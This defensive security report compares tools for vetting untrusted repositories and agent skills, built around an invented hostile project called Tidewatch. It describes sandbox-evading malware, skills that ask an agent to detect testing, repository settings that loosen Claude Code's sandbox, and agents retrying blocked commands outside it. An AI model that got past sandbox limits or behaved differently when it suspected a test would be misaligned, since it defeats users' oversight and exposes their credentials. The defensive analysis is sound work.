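Malware can also check whether it is in a sandbox and do nothing harmful if it is. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) lists several kinds of check, including tests for virtual hardware, delays caused by monitoring, and a person using the mouse or keyboard. In the npm study, Guo and colleagues found that packages with such checks were the hardest evasive malware to detect, with an average detection rate of 39.5%. A skill can also ask the agent to work out whether it is being tested. Repeating the test in varied and more realistic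 environments would catch some of this malware, but no number of runs can rule out malicious behavior that has not yet been triggered.

A sandbox run shows only what a server sent during the test, so it can't rule out that the server will send a different payload later. A scanner that fetches the content itself has the same limitation. If the attacker's server is offline during the test, a hostile project may appear to do nothing.

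### Restricting the agent whatever the verdict

The table shows how two major coding agents limit the commands they run on a user's own machine, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June. The Claude Code column assumes the sandbox is on, except in the first row.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On by default |
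| Network | No sites allowed at first, and new ones normally need approval | Off, and commands that need it require approval |
| Where commands can write | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
| When a command needs more access | The agent can ask to run it outside the sandbox | The agent can ask to run it outside the sandbox |

The limit on writing would stop Tidewatch's destructive clean-up, which many scanners would miss. The command would fail because the neighbouring projects are outside the project folder. This protection disappears if the user starts the agent in the parent folder that holds all the projects.

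A **network allowlist** names the sites that commands may contact. With an empty list, Tidewatch's setup script couldn't fetch its payload until someone approved the address. The 0DIN attack would also fail at first in Claude Code's sandbox, because sandboxed commands have no direct route to the network and DNS lookups normally use UDP, a protocol the sandbox blocks entirely.

An agent that installs packages needs a longer list of allowed domains. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset list for Codex's cloud service that includes GitHub and npm, where anyone can publish. Tidewatch's data-stealing dependency would still download from npm, but it couldn't send anything to an attacker's server that wasn't on the list. The service can also block all requests except those meant for reading data, which makes uploads harder but doesn't stop a payload from being downloaded. Anthropic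 warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can give hostile code a way to send data out.

OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own use of Codex that allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Under this policy, someone would see Tidewatch's address but would still have to decide whether to trust it.

**Withheld credentials.** A payload can't copy a credential that it can't read. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, including credential files, so the user has to list the files and environment variables to protect. Claude Code can then block access to a credential or mask it. With masking, commands see a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to approved sites.

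If Tidewatch's setup script fetched a credential stealer, the stealer would find only placeholders. It might still use a masked credential, because a request to an approved site would carry the real value. Masking an npm token would therefore stop the stealer from taking the token, but perhaps not from publishing a package with it during the session.

Cloud services can restrict access to credentials further. Anthropic's *cloud environments* describes secrets that a session can use without seeing them. Codex's cloud service provides secrets only during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. But setup scripts also have full internet access. If one of them installed Tidewatch's packages, the stealing dependency could run while both the secrets and the network were available.

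**Approval of commands.** An approval request usually shows the command, which may reveal little about a payload the command fetches. For Tidewatch, the request would show only the command to run the project's setup script. Codex can send such requests to a separate reviewing agent, which OpenAI introduced because frequent prompts slow people down. Like a static scan, the reviewer could find the loader but not read the payload. It also reviews only actions that already need approval, so anything the sandbox permits runs unreviewed.

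A coding agent may respond to a blocked download by asking to retry the command outside the sandbox, because the block looks like another setup failure to repair. Claude Code has an option that lets the agent do this, and a retry would give the payload the user's full access. Depending on the mode, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, but in the mode that bypasses permissions, it runs without review. Users can turn off retries outside the sandbox.

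A stranger's repository can also include settings that loosen Claude Code's sandbox, for example by listing commands to run outside the sandbox. Recent versions ignore such settings if the user turned off retries with a command-line option when starting the agent, or if an administrator turned them off centrally. They don't ignore them if the user only turned off retries in their ordinary settings file.

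Anthropic's sandbox covers only shell commands. According to the company's current documentation, file tools, hooks and local tool servers still run directly on the user's machine, so a hostile hook would have the user's full access even with the sandbox on. The documentation is rightly more cautious than Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which stated that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated".

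Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine puts everything the agent starts inside the sandbox, but a malicious payload can still reach whatever the user has placed there. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own restrictions, a malicious project can steal anything the container holds, including the user's Codex credentials.

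## How the tools combine

No single tool deals with all five faults in Tidewatch, so a careful user needs several. Tools can complement each other by checking for different things, as a secret scanner and a package-malware scanner do, or by checking for the same thing and making different mistakes, as two package-malware scanners do. Adding a tool that checks for something else usually gives the user new information. A second tool for the same job may add little except false alarms, and only testing both on the same files can show whether it helps.

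### Tools that look for different things

A shared recall score can't show how well a secret scanner and a package-malware scanner complement each other, because it depends on the mix of faults in the test. Suppose each tool finds 90% of the faults it is built for and none of the others. On a test set of 80 leaked keys and 20 packages that steal data, the secret scanner would have 72% recall and the malware scanner 18%. With 20 keys and 80 packages, the scores would swap. Precision has a similar problem, because an alarm about a leaked key is correct if the test is for exposed credentials but false if it is for hostile projects. It makes more sense to report results separately for each type of fault.

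Tools that seem to do the same job can also look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three scanners that the marketplace ClawHub runs on its skills. VirusTotal mainly checks bundled files for known malware, a static analyser matches patterns in text and code, and SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the access it asks for. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but 82% of those were flagged by only one.

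ClawHub's own automated review, made by a language model that had seen the scanners' results, called 206 of the skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of these and SkillSpector 7%. Of the 25,504 skills that the review called suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. The scanners seem to specialise, but these percentages partly reflect how much weight the model gave each scanner, and they don't show which alarms were correct.

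Different labels can also make two scanners look more complementary than they are. In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted three scanners' reports on 317 malicious skills by how each reported attack worked, and 82% of the resulting findings were each reported by only one scanner. Some of these were duplicates under different labels. In one skill, Cisco's scanner and a scanner called Caterpillar flagged the same installation command, Cisco's as a supply-chain attack and Caterpillar as data exfiltration. Those two scanners together supplied 94% of all the findings, but that figure leaves out anything that all three scanners missed.

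### Tools that make different mistakes

For two tools with the same target, let m₁ and m₂ be their miss rates on malicious items, and f₁ and f₂ their false-positive rates on harmless ones. If the user acts on an alarm from either tool, the rates for the pair are:

Joint misses: M = m₁m₂ + c

Joint false alarms: F = f₁ + f₂ − (f₁f₂ + d)

Here c is the covariance of the two tools' misses, which is positive if they tend to miss the same malicious items, and d is the covariance of their false alarms. If the user acts only when both tools raise an alarm, the miss rate is m₁ + m₂ − M and the false-positive rate is f₁f₂ + d.

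Multiplying the two tools' miss rates gives the pair's miss rate only if c is zero, meaning that when one tool misses a malicious item, the other is no more or less likely to miss it. Testing the tools separately can't establish this. The condition fails if some attacks are hard for every tool, or if the tools share rules or training data. In the worst case, the weaker tool misses everything the better one misses, so the pair misses as much as the better tool alone.

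Running similar scanners may add mostly false alarms, and a medical example shows why. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes patients who took the same bowel cancer test twice. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. The second missed the same patient, so the two together still found 90%, rather than the 99% expected if their errors were independent. False alarms rose from 129 to 177 among the 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate.

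Rules and language models seem to make more independent mistakes than two language models do. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested both kinds of pair on 560 agent actions that a safety check should block. A set of rules and an LLM judge missed the same 1.3% of them, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their separate miss rates. Two LLM judges missed the same 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. No attacker was adapting to the checks in this test. An attacker who can try payloads against both tools will look for one that both miss, so multiplying the tools' average miss rates is not a reliable way to estimate how often that attacker will succeed.

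### What the npm study found

The npm study by Guo and colleagues gives real numbers for GuardDog and OSSGadget. GuardDog matched nothing in 647 of the 6,420 malicious packages and OSSGadget matched nothing in 542. If their misses were independent, the number of packages that both missed would be about

6,420 × (647/6,420) × (542/6,420) ≈ 55

The actual number was 68, or 1.1% of the malware, so multiplication came close.

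This result may make the pair look better than it is, because the experts who labelled the packages relied on code that these two tools had marked. Suppose that 200 of the 1,367 packages the experts rejected were real malware that both tools had missed. The total missed by both would then be 268, compared with only 95 expected if the tools' misses were independent. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same problem in medical studies where only patients with a positive result get a definitive examination, so nobody can count the cases that every test missed.

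A user who acts on an alert from either OSSGadget or GuardDog will also face many false alarms, because OSSGadget flags most harmless packages and adding GuardDog can't remove any of those alerts.

GuardDog and IntelGuard, the two tools with the best individual scores, were much further from independence. The study's recall figures imply that about 166 malicious packages got past both tools, compared with the 40 expected if their misses were independent. Some malware is evidently hard for both to detect. GuardDog caught only 27% of the packages that tamper with web pages, and IntelGuard caught 62.5%. Their false alarms also overlapped. The table shows the results of combining the two tools, and its last two columns apply those results to 10,000 packages, 100 of which are malicious.

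| When the user acts | Recall | Harmless packages flagged (of 7,288) | True alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GuardDog raises an alarm | 89.9% | 179 | 90 | 243 |
| IntelGuard raises an alarm | 93.8% | 108 | 94 | 147 |
| Either does | 97.4% | 258 | 97 | 350 |
| Both do | 86.3% | 29 | 86 | 39 |

The best combination in the study classified 97.21% of all packages correctly, compared with 96.32% for IntelGuard alone. It paired IntelGuard with MalPacDetector, a classifier that checks code for 24 security-related features, and flagged a package if either tool did. By the study's figures, adding MalPacDetector caught about 220 more malicious packages and raised 98 more false alarms.

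Adding the static version of Packj to GuardDog produced 6,015 new false alarms and cut precision from 97% to 50%. Guo and colleagues credit it with 665 new detections, which can't be right because GuardDog missed only 647 malicious packages. Calculated from their recall figures, the number is about 618. With either number, the new false alarms outnumber the new detections by at least nine to one.

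Guo and colleagues conclude that adding a second tool helps if its new detections outweigh its new false alarms, and that combining different methods doesn't guarantee this. The rule is sound, but nearly half the packages in the test were malicious. If only 100 of 10,000 packages were malicious, adding MalPacDetector would produce about three more detections and 133 more false alarms. A registry might find that too many false alarms, but someone installing 100 dependencies would get only one or two extra and might gladly accept them.

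Adding another tool can also make no difference. Two versions of the SAP classifier use the same features and missed almost the same packages, and combining them brought no improvement. In *Beyond F1* (2026), a scanner for AI model files flagged all 70 groups of malicious files and 60 of 65 harmless groups, and adding two more scanners changed neither number.

Tests that contain only malware can't show how many false alarms a combination of tools raises. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) tested 325 pairs drawn from 26 antivirus engines and found that 80 pairs detected every sample, which no single engine did. The test included no harmless files, so any pair containing an engine that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. Combining many tools doesn't guarantee full coverage either. In Gorijala's test of web applications, at least 27 of the 194 credentials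 were missed by all nine secret scanners.

### What each tool would show in Tidewatch

Tidewatch is invented, so the table gives expected results based on how each type of tool works. They are for a package-malware scanner that checks the dependency list as well as the folder, a skill scanner that includes an LLM judge, a sandbox that contains fake credentials, and a network restriction that allows npm but blocks unfamiliar addresses.

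| Fault | Secret scanner | Package-malware scanner | Skill scanner | Sandbox run | Network restriction | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked key | Probably finds it | Nothing | May find it in files it reads | Nothing, unless the program uses the key | No effect, since the key is already public | Who has copied the key |
| Stealing dependency | Nothing | Probably flags it | Only the package's name | Fake credentials leaving the machine | Blocks the theft, but not the installation | Whether the agent installs the version that was scanned |
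| Log upload | Nothing | Nothing, if it skips Markdown | Probably flags it | The upload, but only if a run fails | Blocks it until someone approves the address | Who owns the address |
| Remote script | Nothing | May flag the loader | May flag the loader | A connection and that day's harmless reply | Blocks it until someone approves the address | What the server will send next time |
| Destructive clean-up | Nothing | Probably nothing | May flag it | The deletion, if there are decoy folders to delete | No effect | Whether the user wants those folders deleted |

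The clean-up is the hardest fault to catch with these tools because most of them don't check for deletions. A user who counts clean results might therefore be wrongly reassured. Limiting where commands can write is more dependable here.

### An order of checks

Each check should finish before the files it covers can take effect. If two checks are equally urgent, the one that requires fewer resources should run first. An alarm should usually lead to a closer look rather than immediate rejection, because false alarms accumulate across checks. If five independent checks each flagged 5% of harmless projects, about 23% of harmless projects would be flagged at least once.

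1. Before cloning, look for evidence that the repository's author can't easily fake, such as a link from a known organisation's own website. This takes minutes and may settle the matter before any file reaches the machine. A false alarm means turning away an honest but obscure project, so obscurity alone is a weak reason to refuse. Choose a specific commit at this point, so that every later step uses the same files.

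2. Set up a virtual machine or container without personal files or real credentials, and clone into it. This comes before the scans because scanners have flaws too, and some settings run code as soon as a program opens the folder. Anyone who has to work on their own machine can run a secret scanner over it first and remove the credentials they don't need. Rahman and colleagues warn that frequent false alerts tire people out when a scanner interrupts their work, but a one-off search costs only the time to look through the hits.

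3. Check the files that can start programs automatically, including hooks, editor tasks, Git settings and tests. Do this before opening the folder in an editor or agent. Honest projects have such files as well, so false alarms will be common, but most of the files are short and quick to read.

4. Scan the instruction files, documentation and setup scripts before the agent reads them, using both rules and a separate LLM judge. For marketplaces, Chen and colleagues suggest that rules screen every skill and a language model reviews only the roughly 2% that the rules can't settle, which would cut the cost about fiftyfold. The drawback is that the model never sees an attack that the rules score as harmless, and their own rules missed every destructive skill in the test. A single repository is usually small enough for the model to read all the relevant files. False alarms may be frequent, and a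 model doesn't always reduce them. When Truong-Le and colleagues switched on the language model in Cisco's scanner, it flagged 40 of 60 harmless skills instead of 33 and caught slightly fewer malicious ones. They used a small model, so a stronger one might do better. At this stage, an alarm is best treated as a pointer to the lines worth reading.

5. Scan the exact package versions in the lockfile before installing them. At the speeds in the npm study, GuardDog would check 100 packages in about four minutes and SocketAI in about four hours, so it makes sense to start with the fast tool and use a slower one on anything doubtful. At GuardDog's false-positive rate, 100 harmless packages would produce two or three false alarms. In the company trial by Montaruli and colleagues, reviewing about one false alarm a day took an engineer a few minutes.

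6. Run a secret scanner on the repository itself. This can wait until after the more urgent checks, because a leaked key mainly endangers its owner. For the same reason, a hit shouldn't stop the project from running, and a false alarm costs little unless the user reports it to the maintainers.

7. Install and run the project in the sandbox with fake credentials and decoy folders. The earlier scans help here by showing which conditions to create, such as a failed run to trigger Tidewatch's log upload. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate kind of evidence but too expensive to gather easily for a whole marketplace. For one project it takes minutes, plus the time to work out whether an unfamiliar connection is a legitimate download.

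8. Keep the restrictions on during the real work, with a short list of allowed sites, writing limited to the project folder, and no retries outside the sandbox. They have to be in place before the agent starts, and they matter most for payloads that every earlier check missed. A false alarm here is a blocked download that the project needs. If that happens often, the user will get used to approving requests, so it is better to allow the necessary sites in advance and save the prompts for unfamiliar ones.
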